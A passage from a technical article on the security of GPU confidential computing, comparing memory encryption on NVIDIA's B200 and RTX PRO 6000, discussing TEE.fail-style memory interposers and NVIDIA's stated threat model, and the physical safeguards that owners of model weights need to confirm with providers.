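| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition | Separate chips on the card | Yes; the GPU encrypts traffic to and from them |

The 2025 release notes describe the B200 and the RTX PRO 6000 in consecutive entries but mention memory encryption only for the RTX PRO 6000. The B200's memory is inside the package like the H100's, so NVIDIA had less reason to encrypt it and probably left it in plaintext. The omission isn't proof, though, and a general statement that Blackwell encrypts its memory shouldn't count as evidence about the B200.

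A TEE.fail-style interposer wouldn't fit an H100 or a B200, because HBM has no socket for it. On the RTX PRO 6000, the wires to the memory chips are easier to reach, so the type of encryption matters. NVIDIA doesn't specify the type in the release notes, so it isn't clear whether equal data produces equal ciphertext, as it does on the CPUs.

Memory encryption also wouldn't block reads through the BAR windows. A GPU that encrypts its memory has to decrypt the data to use it, so a read that got past the firewall could still return plaintext. Encryption protects against probes on the memory wires, so the GPU still needs the firewall to block reads over the bus.

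### What NVIDIA leaves out of scope

Nertney and Mandakolathur list the threats that confidential mode should withstand: software attacks, basic physical attacks, attacks on the cryptography, and attempts to restore old software or replay old data. They exclude denial of service and "sophisticated physical attacks".

They don't define the line between basic and sophisticated attacks, but their examples give some idea. Their basic example is a PCIe bus analyser, a common test instrument that sits between the host and the GPU and records all traffic. In confidential mode, it would record ciphertext. For a sophisticated attack, Gu and colleagues give the example of opening the chip's package to probe the memory inside.

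TEE.fail lies between these examples, but much closer to the first. Two months before its disclosure, Nertney and Mandakolathur stated as a goal that interposers "on buses such as PCIe and DDR memory cannot leak data or code". NVIDIA controls the encryption on the PCIe side, but the paper's design relies on the CPU makers to protect the VM's memory, and Intel and AMD exclude interposer attacks from their guarantees. An owner who reads only NVIDIA's document could reasonably believe that the system protects against this attack.

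The same paper recommends restricted entry to the data centre, vetted technicians and separate management networks. A server that holds valuable weights needs these measures to guard against attacks that memory encryption can't stop. The owner of the weights has to confirm them with the provider because no attestation report covers them.
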